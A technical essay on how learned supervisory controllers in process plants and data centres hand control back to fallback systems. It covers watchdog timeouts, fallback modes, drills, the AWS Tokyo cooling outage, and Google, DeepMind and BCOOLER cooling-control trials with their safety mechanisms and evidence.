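A watchdog timeout of three missed cycles can remove a controller that is still working, because missed cycles are rarely independent. In the earlier shadow-mode example, the optimiser took 8 seconds on most cycles and 140 seconds when several limits were active. A cycle that begins on the minute normally sends its heartbeat 8 seconds later. If the next cycle takes 140 seconds, the gap between heartbeats is 192 seconds, and a three-minute timer expires. The handover would then happen while the plant is at several limits, which is a bad time for it. Engineers can set the timeout from the gaps recorded in the shadow log, or cap the time the optimiser may take.

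The heartbeat shows only that the program is running. If a failed sensor makes the controller write 365 °C every minute, the heartbeat still looks normal.

### Other reasons to remove authority

| Trigger | How the DCS detects it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communication | The heartbeat stops | Misses tend to come together |
| Bad sensor data | A reading is frozen, out of range or flagged by the instrument | The old loop may need the same sensor |
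| No feasible move | The optimiser reports that no move satisfies all its limits | A reinforcement-learning policy always returns a number, so it never reports this |
| Limits reached | The setpoint stays at its clamp while the error grows | Optimisers normally run at limits, so time at the clamp is not enough by itself |
| Leaving the operating envelope | Feed rate or another condition passes its approved range | Near the boundary, control could switch back and forth |
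| Operator's switch | Someone presses it | The switch has to work when the learned controller's computer is dead |

Sensor failure is the easiest row in the table to underestimate. If the tray thermometer fails, the old temperature loop cannot take over, because it uses the same thermometer. Yokogawa's PID block can switch to manual and freeze the valve when a measurement is bad, but only if engineers have selected that option.

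The conditions for returning control to the learned controller should be stricter than those for removing it. If the envelope ends at 80 percent of design feed, the controller might regain authority only above 83 percent. Yokogawa offers eight shedding options: four fallback modes, each with or without automatic return. Automatic return suits a brief network fault. But if the link drops for four minutes in every ten and the timer is set to three minutes, control switches 12 times an hour. Requiring an operator to restore the controller prevents this and prompts someone to find out what happened, but a busy shift may leave a good controller switched off for days.

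### Where control goes

Vendors support most of the possible fallback modes. Yokogawa's loop can continue with the operator's setpoint or freeze the valve. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* include a preset value for the setpoint. Emerson's output block can wait for a set time after a fault, then either hold its value or go to a preset one. The manuals explain how to configure these options and leave the choice to the plant.

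| Fallback | Suits | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setpoint | A steady plant and a short outage | A disturbance is under way, or the last setpoint was the mistake |
| Return to the operator's value | A value someone entered recently | The value dates from a different feed or season |
| Hand over to the old rules | Conditions the rules have handled before | The learned controller has taken the plant somewhere else |
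| Move to a safe state | A hazard that is close | The move itself causes an upset, or the equipment fails to make it |

Holding the last setpoint is the gentlest choice, but it can leave the plant at the wrong one. Suppose the controller raises the steam from 10.0 to 10.6 tonnes an hour to deal with a slug of cold feed, and then its computer fails. When the feed warms up again, the steam stays at 10.6 and the column overheats. In the failed-sensor case, holding keeps the heater at the 365 °C that the fault produced. A setpoint from ten minutes before the fault would be better, if the DCS stores one.

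Returning to the operator's value is safer with a narrow clamp. A band of ±5 °C around that value limits the return step to 5 °C, however old the value is. Widening the band to ±10 °C doubles the largest possible step, so the return step also needs rechecking beforehand.

Google keeps its older rules as a backup in its data centres. Old rules seem a natural fallback because they ran the plant for years, but their record covers only the states they produced. In an invented example, a distillation column normally runs with a tray at 92 °C. In winter, when the cooling water is cold, the learned controller lowers the column pressure to save steam. Liquids boil at lower temperatures under lower pressure, so the right tray temperature for the same purity is now 86 °C. If the controller then loses its authority, the old rules raise the steam flow by 0.3 tonnes an hour every ten minutes while the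 tray is below 90 °C. Within an hour the column gets 1.8 tonnes an hour more steam than it needs. The heavy component rises up the column and spoils the top product, and the extra vapour may flood the trays.

One remedy is for the DCS to hold the last setpoints, raise the pressure to its normal value in small steps over an hour, and only then hand control of the column to the old rules. During that hour, only the base-layer loops correct disturbances. Another remedy is to shrink the operating envelope to the states from which the old rules recover in a simulator, which gives up some of the savings.

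Plants can also run shadow mode in reverse. While the learned controller runs the column, the old rules keep calculating setpoints, which are logged but not applied. A growing gap between the two controllers' setpoints is an early warning that fallback would cause a large step. In the winter example, the log would show the old rules' steam setpoint rising as soon as the tray fell below 90 °C, weeks before the plant needed to fall back on them.

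### Fallback in the middle of an upset

A late handover can leave the fallback with a problem it cannot solve. Consider a reactor that heats itself up, so that a temperature deviation $x$ grows by 20 percent at each step unless cooling removes some of it:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) - c(t), \qquad c(t) \le 1$$

The cooling system can remove at most 1 degree per step, so it can lower the temperature only if the growth, $0.2x$, is less than 1, that is, if $x$ is below 5. Above 5, no controller can recover the reactor through cooling alone.

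Suppose the learned controller's computer fails just as a disturbance pushes $x$ to 3, while the extra cooling is zero. The DCS holds the extra cooling at zero until the watchdog times out.

| Steps before the old controller takes over | Deviation at takeover | Result with full cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | Recovers |
| 1 | 3.60 | Recovers |
| 2 | 4.32 | Recovers slowly |
| 3 | 5.18 | Runs away |

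The timeout of three missed cycles gave few false trips, but it is one cycle too long here. In the last row, the only useful fallback is a safe state, such as cutting off the feed. The right timeout therefore depends on how quickly the process can pass the point where the old controller could still recover it. A slow column might take an hour to get there. For a faster process, the plant can use a shorter timeout and accept more false trips, or keep the learned controller further from that point.

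### A fallback that failed in Tokyo

Data centre operators have published some of the most detailed accounts of supervisory control failing. On 23 August 2019, servers in one part of the Tokyo region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) overheated and shut down. According to AWS's explanation, quoted in Tech Monitor (2019), the control system that managed and optimised the cooling ran on several computers so that one could take over if another failed. During a takeover, a bug in a supplier's software caused so much traffic between the control system and the cooling equipment that the control system stopped responding.

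AWS had planned for the cooling equipment to go to maximum cooling if the control system was lost, which is a sensible safe state because it wastes energy but protects the servers. According to the Japanese version of AWS's summary, reposted as *東京(AP-NORTHEAST-1)リージョンでのAmazonEC2およびAmazonEBSサービスイベントの概要、2019年8月23日* (2020), this worked in most of the data centre, but in the rest the cooling shut down. Engineers then tried a "purge" mode that expels hot air, and according to The Stack (2026) that failed too.

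That left the cooling to the operators, who had lost most of their information about it along with the control system. They had to inspect the equipment and set it to maximum cooling by hand. Some of the small industrial computers running the air handlers had also stopped responding and needed a reset. According to the AWS status text for customers, preserved in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*, the first shutdowns came at 8:36 p.m. Pacific time and the chillers returned at 11:21 p.m., 2 hours and 45 minutes later.

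Afterwards, AWS disabled the takeover mode that had triggered the bug and trained its local staff to recognise and fix the problem. Earlier training might have shortened the outage.

Staff were the last resort in other outages as well, and various things slowed them down:

- At a Microsoft site in Australia, workers could restart five chillers by hand, but Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* reports that the night team was too small to do it in time.
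- At an AWS site in Frankfurt, operators would normally have restored the cooling before any servers were affected. Data Center Dynamics reports that a fire-suppression system went off and kept them out.
- At Alibaba's Hong Kong data centre in December 2022, the logic that controlled the chillers as a group prevented staff from starting one on its own, according to a summary on BestHub.

The Hong Kong case is the most relevant to plants that add a supervisory controller, because the group logic kept restricting the equipment when people needed to run it by hand. None of these accounts attributes the failure to a learned controller. Comparable public accounts of a learned controller handing back control in a process plant are hard to find, perhaps because few plants have learned controllers and companies seldom publish reports of upsets.

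### Testing the way back

Engineers can test a fallback before the controller has any real authority. They set every clamp to the present setpoint, so the controller is formally in charge but cannot move anything. They then unplug the network cable, stop the counter while the communication program keeps running, freeze a sensor reading, give the optimiser limits no move can satisfy, and ask an operator to press the switch with the learned controller's computer turned off. For each fault, they record how long the handover took, how far the valve jumped, whether an alarm sounded, and whether the operator could tell if the learned controller or the fallback had control.

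These drills test the wiring and the timers, but not a handover with the column at 86 °C, because the plant stays in its usual state while the clamps are closed. Testing that handover takes a second set of drills, run after the controller has moved the process as far as its limits allow, first in a simulator and then on the plant in calm conditions. Handovers during an upset can also be tested in the simulator, since nobody would deliberately cause an upset in a live reactor.

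The number of drills limits how reliable a plant can claim its fallback is. If 30 independent drills all succeed, the chance that the fallback fails is below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That is close to the factor of 10 in risk reduction that the 2003 safety standard lets a plant claim for ordinary control. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent would take about 300 drills without a failure, and even those would provide little evidence about a failure that nobody thought to simulate, like the one in Tokyo.

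Drills also need repeating, because changes to the system can affect the handover. A wider clamp increases how far the output may have to move to return to its fallback value, a new model may need more computing time than the timeout allows, and a changed network can break the heartbeat. Operators also need the practice, since they may have little recent experience of running the plant themselves. Some drills should therefore take place at night, with the usual night staff.

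## Data-centre cooling: from recommendations to direct control

In a well-known case, Google first used a learned controller to advise on cooling in its data centres, then gave it direct control. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Air handling units blow the hot air over coils carrying cold water, and chillers and cooling towers cool the water. Base-layer control loops run the fans, pumps and valves. Before the AI system, the setpoints came from operators and fixed rules.

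### The 2016 recommendations

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of neural networks predicted the building's future power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could rule out settings that would break an operating limit. Operators vetted the system's recommendations and made the changes themselves.

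In a test at a live data centre, PUE fell when engineers turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Evans and Gao report a 40 percent reduction in cooling energy, which cut overhead (all the energy that doesn't reach the computers) by 15 percent. The saving for the whole building is much smaller. If the computers draw 10 megawatts and the building draws 11.2, the overhead is 1.2 megawatts, and cutting it by 15 percent saves 0.18 megawatts, or 1.6 percent of the total.

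Switching the system on and off is a better test than comparing one year with the next, because the building and the season stay the same. But the published graph shows a single "typical" day, and the recommendations could have been on during its coolest hours. Evans and Gao also describe the saving both as "up to" 40 percent and as consistently 40 percent. They promised a fuller publication. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by other Google researchers as criticising the 40 percent claim for lacking peer review, but the 2018 paper contains no such criticism.

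### Why operators wanted direct control

Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. This saves power with fans because a fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed, but each uses about an eighth of the power, so together they use about a quarter.

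Carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The direct controller that followed chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At one minute each, carrying them out by hand would take a person nearly five hours a day.

Google's performance graph for direct control starts in September 2017, 14 months after the first announcement. Gamble and Gao do not say how many recommendations operators had rejected by then, or what standard the system had to meet before it was allowed to change settings itself.

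With direct control, operators review an unexpected change after the system has made it. During a tornado watch in the American Midwest, the system gave a cooling plant settings that operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). They looked more closely and concluded that the settings saved energy in those conditions, though in advisory mode they might have refused the change.

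### Eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms, most in a single phrase each. The failures and gaps in this table are inferred from those descriptions.

| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The networks are wrong about unfamiliar settings | Networks that are confidently wrong |
| Two-layer verification | A forbidden command leaves the cloud, or a fault alters it on the way | A limit missing from both lists |
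| Constant communication between cloud and plant | The link fails and the last settings go stale | A working link that carries bad data |
| Continuous monitoring of safety constraints | Permitted settings still lead to a violation, for instance after a pump fails | A hazard that no sensor measures |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Nobody reacts to the violation in time | A neutral state that doesn't suit the conditions |
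| Smooth transfer during failover | The change of controller causes a jump | A slow drift after the transfer |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | The AI is off and the plant still needs setpoints | Conditions the rules have never handled |
| Human override | A problem that the software doesn't detect | Operators who don't notice it either |

The "neutral state" has no published definition. It could mean fixed safe settings or the old rules. That choice is important, as the Tokyo outage showed, because it determines what the equipment does when it loses its supervisory controller. Gamble and Gao also do not report how often any of the eight mechanisms has acted. A count of blocked commands, failovers and overrides would be better evidence of safety than a list of the mechanisms.

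### One check in the cloud and one in the building

In two-layer verification, the cloud software first checks its chosen settings against constraints that the operators wrote. It then sends the settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them.

In a hypothetical example, the cloud list allows chilled water down to 7 °C, but a technician has taken one chiller out of service and set a temporary local minimum of 9 °C. If the cloud controller sends a setpoint of 8 °C, it passes the cloud check but fails the local one. The local check also protects the plant if someone breaks into the cloud system, provided the intruder can't change the local limits too.

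Two checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each misses one bad command in 100, and the misses are independent, one bad command in 10,000 gets through both. If a fifth of each check's misses come from an error that both lists share, about one in 500 gets through. Engineers who copy the local limits from the cloud list therefore lose much of the benefit of the second check.

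### Discarding low-confidence actions

The software estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible combinations of settings and drops those with low confidence. Gamble and Gao do not explain how it calculates confidence. A common method is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. DeepMind's patents describe a design that would allow this. The first claim of one, reproduced in RPX's *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, describes passing each combination through models specific to each operating constraint. A later patent, granted in December 2023 and listed in Justia's *Patents by Inventor Jim Gao*, describes using an ensemble of models to score the combinations for efficiency.

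Suppose five networks predict the power use of two combinations. For the first, their predictions range from 495 to 505 kilowatts and average 500. For the second, they range from 410 to 560 and average 475. An optimiser that only minimises the average prediction picks the second, while one that first discards options on which the networks disagree widely picks the first.

The optimiser tends to pick combinations of settings that the model overrates. If 1,000 combinations are equally good and each prediction has an independent random error of 2 percent, the one with the best prediction will look about 6.5 percent better than it is. Similar combinations have related errors, so the real bias would be smaller, but it still grows when the search covers billions of options.

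Networks trained on the same logs can make the same error, which the filter then lets through. The filter also keeps the system away from settings that operators have rarely used, some of which may be better.

### From 12 percent to about 30

Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30 percent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period, and more data could let more settings pass the confidence filter. They planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured.

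The 2016 figure compares cooling energy with the recommendations on and off. The 2018 figure of 12 percent compares kilowatts per ton of cooling, the energy needed to remove a fixed amount of heat, with the time before AI control. The 12 percent is therefore not what remained of the 2016 saving after Google added the limits.

That measure adjusts for how much heat the servers produce, but not for the weather. A plant may need 0.5 kilowatts per ton in January and 0.7 in July under the same control. It would then look 17 percent better in January than an average baseline of 0.6, without any improvement in control. Google's graph begins in September, so the following months were colder, and one operator praised the system for learning to use winter conditions to make colder water. The season could therefore explain part of the climb, though it should matter less by July if the average covers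 most of a year. The graph is labelled as a trailing twelve-month average, although the controller had run for only about nine months, and Gamble and Gao don't explain the difference.

New equipment or better maintenance would also improve the figure. If the baseline predates 2016, the practices operators learned from the recommendations would improve it too. Switching the controller off on randomly chosen days across the year would even out these effects between on and off days, and the off days would also serve as fallback drills.

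### Does it count as reinforcement learning?

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* calls Google's system a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe neural networks that predict the results of possible actions and software that picks the best permitted one. This fits the description of a neural process model combined with an optimiser. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) classifies neural models that predict PUE as predictive modelling, separately from reinforcement learning.

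Whether Google's data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of definition. Some researchers apply the term to any system that learns how its actions affect the world and then plans with that knowledge. Others reserve it for systems that learn a policy, or the long-term value of actions, from rewards. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from DeepMind and Google, uses the term for a successor system in commercial buildings. Google's record comes from software that searches among permitted actions, so it gives plant operators weaker evidence about a policy that has no such search.

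### Three hours of random moves

A different Google team gave a learned controller authority over a server floor almost at once. In 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, reported on a system that set the fan speed and water valve of each of several dozen air handling units. It began with a model that predicted no change whatever the controls did. For about three hours, the software moved every control at random:

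$$u(t+1) = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u(t)+v)\big), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

The limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ came from past operation, and $\Delta$ was the largest change allowed in one 30-second step. The software fitted a linear model to the results, which a model-predictive controller used to control cooling on the data-centre floor.

The team compared this model with two others, and each ran the floor for about a day.

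| Training data | Cost score, fans and water (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random moves | 110.2 |
| A week of logs from the existing PID loops | 117.9 |
| 3 hours under a controller that always made the move it currently thought best | 140.4 |

The week of logs held 56 times as much data but produced a worse model and the least accurate control. The old control loops kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn that offset and miss the effect of the valves. Logs from a building running under feedback control have this problem.

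A reviewer pointed out in the published NIPS reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) that the incoming water was at a different temperature during the third model's run. However, the models ranked in the same order in all four combinations of water temperature and server load that the team compared.

The evidence comparing MPC with the existing PID loops is thinner, because the team compared one day of MPC with one week of PID. MPC's cost score was 17.9 percent lower, and later work has quoted this figure as a cost reduction. The saving in money was 6 percent when MPC used the same temperature target as the PID loops, and about 9 percent when it regulated the air in front of the servers directly. The PID loops were cheaper when the water was cold and the load was low.

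The approach suits a plant where random moves inside narrow limits do little harm. Heat builds up gradually on a large server floor, and there is no batch of product to spoil. A reviewer still asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points, in addition to limiting the steps.

### Four cooling units, then six, then all

The most detailed public account of staged closed-loop control in a data centre comes from China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a policy in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing site. Like DeepThermal, the boiler project that Xianyuan Zhan also led, the policy learned only from logs, but here it wrote fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units every five minutes.

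The researchers first inspected the candidate policies' outputs in open loop. The data centre's operator then let the best policy control 4 of the 10 or 11 units in a room, with PID loops running the rest. After that went well, the operator extended the policy's control to 6 units and finally to all of them.

| Units under the policy | When (2024) | Saving, room A | Saving, room B |
|---|---|---|---|
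| 4 | May | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | September | 16% | 16% |
| All | October–November | 21% | 20% |

These savings cover only the energy used by the cooling units in the rooms, relative to the servers' energy use, and exclude the chillers and cooling towers. In room B, the units' energy use fell from about 6.0 to 4.85 percent of the servers' energy use.

The table compares every stage with a few hours of PID control on two days in May, which is a weak baseline for the autumn runs. Two other comparisons are stronger. When the policy took over all the units, their energy use fell while the incoming water temperature and the speed of the water pumps stayed about the same. In room B, the policy controlled four units for 14 days, and PID controlled the same units for the next 14. The units used less energy under the policy at every level of server load. Independent replication would be useful, since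 the data-centre company Global Data Solutions helped to fund the work and some of its employees are co-authors.

The result seems to conflict with that of Lazic and colleagues, whose model did badly when trained on PID logs. But Lazic and colleagues used one week of logs, while Zhan and colleagues had 15 to 20 months and built the room's layout and a physical symmetry into their model. Their training also penalises moves that differ from the logged ones, and they found that loosening this penalty somewhat tended to increase the savings.

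They also smoothed the output by averaging the policy's latest action with the four before it. If one faulty action is a fan speed of 100 percent and the other four are 50 percent, the fan runs at 60 percent. Averaging also slows the response, so a real change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to reach the fan in full.

Partial control made the early stages safer but less informative. If the policy had let an aisle grow too warm, the nearby units on PID would probably have cooled it. Once the policy ran every unit, no PID units remained to do this, so the four-unit record is weak evidence of how the policy would recover from its own mistakes across a whole room.

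The researchers report no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as one in about 670 hours, or roughly one a month. Many of those hours came from the partial stages. Two other learned controllers, tested on a 22-server rig where a failure would do less harm, saved energy but let the air exceed its temperature limit.

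## Two chiller plants: a controller retrained every day

DeepMind and Google next tried their data-centre method on buildings run by other organisations. With Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, they gave a learned controller called BCOOLER authority over the chiller plant on a university campus, and then over one in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes these trials in much more detail than Gamble and Gao gave for the data centres. BCOOLER retrained every day on the latest data, so each day's model had never run the plant before.

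### Twelve settings every five minutes

In both plants, one loop carried cold water from the chillers to the building, and a second carried the heat to the cooling towers. Before BCOOLER, fixed rules determined which machines ran and at what setpoints.

BCOOLER chose 12 values every five minutes, among them the water temperature of each chiller, the flow through the pumps, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, forecast the plant's energy use and 24 other quantities over the next 15 minutes. The software generated as many as 100,000 combinations of settings and discarded any whose forecast came too close to a limit. For example, suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average. The software adds the standard deviation of their forecasts to that average,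 so it keeps the combination if the standard deviation is 0.3 °F (a total of 44.9 °F) but drops it if the standard deviation is 0.5 °F (45.1 °F).

From the remaining combinations, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5 percent of steps, or about 14 times a day, it instead favoured promising combinations that the networks disagreed about, to learn from the result. It had full authority to make these test moves, but only within the same limits.

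There were 59 limits on the settings and 24 on measurements. The software guaranteed the limits on settings by never generating a combination that broke one. The measurement limits held only as far as the forecasts were right, and the team accepted small violations. In one of the trials, BCOOLER kept to the measurement limits about as well as the old rules did.

Writing the limits down was hard. Facility managers can tell whether a particular situation is acceptable, but nobody had asked them for a complete list before. One temperature limit depended on six other measurements and preset values. Some limits conflicted, so at times it was impossible to satisfy them all. The team also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, and several times found that the old rules allowed operation that BCOOLER's limits prohibited. It worked with Trane to relax those limits. The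 plant had already run that way under the old rules, which supported each change but didn't show how BCOOLER would behave under the looser limits.

The team used a new hand-written rule, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to set the number of running chillers. To prevent cycling, chillers could switch on and off no more than once every two hours, so one could be turned off only if the others would be enough for the next two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team didn't let them make this decision. The savings come from the rule and the learned controller together, and the trials can't show how much each contributed.

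### Alternate days with the old rules

BCOOLER and the old rules alternated days for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every weekday once every two weeks. The team dropped the first two hours after each handover so that the state left by one controller would not affect the other's results. It grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group.

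The sorting matters if one controller happens to get the easier days, as in this invented case.

| | Mild hours | Hot hours | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 60 hours at 300 kW | 40 hours at 600 kW | 420 kW |
| Old rules | 40 hours at 330 kW | 60 hours at 630 kW | 510 kW |

The saving is 9 percent in mild hours and 5 percent in hot ones, or about 7 percent overall. Comparing the plain averages, without separating mild from hot hours, gives an apparent saving of 18 percent.

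Measured this way, BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than the old rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's 2018 figures, which came from a comparison with past performance. Engineers had also tuned the old rules before the trials, which made them harder to beat than those at an average plant.

The trials covered only part of a year, between warm and cool weather. One ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021. BCOOLER saved most when the weather was cool and the load low, perhaps because machines near full capacity leave the controller few options, so savings over a whole year in a hot climate would probably be smaller. The savings also grew during the trial, and the team could not tell whether the reason was more data, software fixes or cooler weather. Dropping two hours of data after each switch between controllers may also be too little. If BCOOLER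 left the building slightly warm and cooling it down under the old rules took half the next day, the comparison would overstate BCOOLER's savings. Dropping six hours instead and checking whether the result changes would test this.

Alternating days would also have hidden any fault that takes three days to build up, because BCOOLER ran for only 24 hours at a time, each time starting from the state the old rules had left. But three months of alternate days included about 90 handovers, half of them back to the old rules. That is far more practice than most drills would give, although the controller was usually working during these handovers.

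### How BCOOLER lost control

According to the paper's appendix on AI safety, the old rules ran each plant by default. BCOOLER could send settings, but they took effect only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before passing it to the equipment.

BCOOLER was removed automatically if it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if a bug or conflicting limits kept it from producing any settings. Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could also remove it by hand if its settings made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could return.

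The first trigger acts only after the plant has crossed a limit. That is acceptable when the water is a degree too warm, but it would not be for a reactor that can run away. The paper doesn't report how much violation was tolerated or how often BCOOLER was removed from control. It mentions that the team discovered some faulty sensor data only because BCOOLER had been removed.

### A model that ignored its own actions

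At the start, the team had less than a year of records from the old rules and no accurate simulator. Many settings never changed in those records. A network trained on the records forecast energy use well, but its forecast often stayed the same when the team changed the settings in its input.

An invented example shows why nobody would notice from the forecasts. Suppose each extra degree on a chiller's setpoint saves 10 kW, and influences that no model can predict add a random error of 15 kW. Under the old rules, the setpoint varies with a standard deviation of only 0.2 °F. A model that ignores the setpoint then has a typical error of

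$$\sqrt{15^2 + (10 \times 0.2)^2} \approx 15.1 \text{ kW},$$

against 15 kW for a perfect model. If a new controller varies the setpoint with a standard deviation of 3 °F, the error becomes

$$\sqrt{15^2 + (10 \times 3)^2} \approx 33.5 \text{ kW}.$$

The model also can't help choose a setpoint, because it predicts the same power for every setpoint. It would still pass a forecast check in shadow mode for as long as the old rules ran the plant.

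### Changing one setting at a time

The team therefore took the data recorded at a given moment, changed one setting while holding everything else fixed, and compared the change in the model's forecast with the change engineers expected. In one test, the team moved the chillers' setpoint half a degree up and down from its recorded value of 42 °F.

The expected changes came from engineering knowledge checked against the records. At similar outdoor conditions, for instance, two chillers used more power than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling, and less when it needed 800. (A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kW of heat.) The team collected a few dozen relationships like this and combined them into one score:

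$$\text{score} = \text{average over } r \text{ and } d \text{ of } \frac{|\text{predicted change}_{d,r} - \text{expected change}_{d,r}|}{n_r}$$

Here $r$ is a relationship, $d$ is a recorded moment, and $n_r$ puts the relationships on a common scale. A lower score is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

To fix the fault that the tests exposed, the team cut the networks' input measurements from 176 to 50 and chose separate inputs for different groups of forecasts. With fewer measurements, the networks had to use the settings. The team accepted that this sometimes raised the ordinary forecast error.

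Even then, the model had not learned how the number of condenser-water pumps, which use a lot of power, affected the total. The team solved this by training only on data from days when BCOOLER controlled the plant and discarding the data from the old rules, although there was about ten times as much of it. Lazic and colleagues had similarly found that three hours of random moves produced a better model than a week of logs. The chiller team couldn't measure how much any single change helped, because the trials were too short to run two versions side by side under comparable conditions.

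Response tests cover only relationships that engineers already know, and they change one setting at a time, while BCOOLER could change many together. An average can also hide a serious error. Suppose model A misses 29 relationships by 0.2 and the thirtieth by 3.0, perhaps because it has the direction of the effect wrong. Its average error is 0.293. Model B misses all 30 by 0.3, for an average of 0.300, so A ranks higher. A plant can avoid this by also setting a maximum error for each relationship and rejecting any model that gets the direction of a known effect wrong.

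### When the plant changes under the model

BCOOLER learned to work around badly calibrated sensors. In one case, a limit of 45 °F applied to the main supply sensor, which read 2 °F lower than the sensor inside a chiller. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main sensor read 45 °F.

Suppose a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor overnight, causing a jump like one in the trial records. The same 47 °F setpoint now produces water that the main sensor measures at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit. The automatic removal might catch the error, but only once the water is too warm.

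Retraining may be slow to correct for a change in the difference between two sensors, because BCOOLER trained on all the data it had collected. Suppose a model learns the average difference from 30 days of data in which the difference was 2 °F. If the difference then drops to zero, the model's estimate is 60/31, or 1.94 °F, after one day and still 1 °F after 30 days. A neural network may adapt faster if its inputs reveal the change, but the team would need to check. Reverting to an earlier model doesn't help, because that model also learned the old difference.

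Equipment changes cause similar jumps. Dirt and mineral scale reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. The software that turned BCOOLER's settings into commands for the equipment also changed several times during the trials.

### What a retrained controller should repeat

The paper does not make clear whether every daily model had to pass the response tests or only models with a new design, and it gives no pass mark. The schedule below is one reasonable answer, based on the ways learned controllers failed at the chiller plants and elsewhere.

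| Event | Tests before the model gets control | Limits afterwards | What to return to if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine retraining on the same kind of data | All response tests, plus a replay of the last day's readings to compare its settings with earlier models' | Unchanged | The last accepted model |
| New inputs, network design or training method | All response tests, new ones for any new input, and a shadow run of a week or more | Tight, then wider in steps | The last accepted model |
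| Sensor recalibrated or replaced | Response tests on data from after the change | Tight for every setting that affects the sensor's reading | The old rules |
| Equipment cleaned, repaired or replaced | Response tests with new expected values for that equipment | Tight for that equipment | The old rules, if they suit the new equipment |
| Clamp or move limit widened | Small test moves beyond the old limit | One limit widened at a time | The same model with the old limits |
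| Command software changed | A fallback drill, and a check that the equipment receives the value the controller chose | Clamped to the present setpoints at first | The previous software |

A plant's rollback copy has to include the model's limits and input settings, because nobody has tested the old model with the new limits.

Alternating daily between the old rules and a learned model makes shadow runs easy, because a new model can run in shadow on the days the rules control the plant. It is a better test to run the new model in shadow while the previous learned model is in control, because the two are likely to bring the plant to similar states.

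Frequent retraining also gives harmful models more chances to pass the tests. Suppose one retraining in 100 produces a harmful model and the tests catch nine out of ten of those. A harmful model would then get through about once in three years with daily retraining and about once in 80 years with monthly retraining. BCOOLER's developers had reason to retrain often, because each day produced only about 300 examples and the facility manager expected the controller to match the old rules within a few weeks. But each new day's data adds proportionally less, about 11 percent to the existing data on the tenth day and about 0.3 percent on the three-hundredth. A plant could therefore begin with daily retraining and slow down to weekly or monthly, with an extra retraining whenever equipment or sensors change. DeepThermal, which only advised operators, allowed for retraining every few months.

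### Does a retrained model count as a change?

Some plants also have legal duties when they alter a process. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, published the main American rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, in February 1992. With some exceptions, it covers processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place. The rule would cover a large butene column but normally not an ordinary chiller plant.

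OSHA's current *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the affected staff before the changed part of the process starts up.

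The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A new valve of the same type and rating clearly qualifies. The rule does not mention learned models, so whether a retrained one qualifies seems to depend on how the plant wrote the specification. If the specification names one trained model, every retraining is a change, and a plant that retrains daily would need 365 reviews a year. If it sets out the inputs, limits, operating envelope and test scores that any model must meet, a retrained model that meets them could reasonably count as a replacement in kind.

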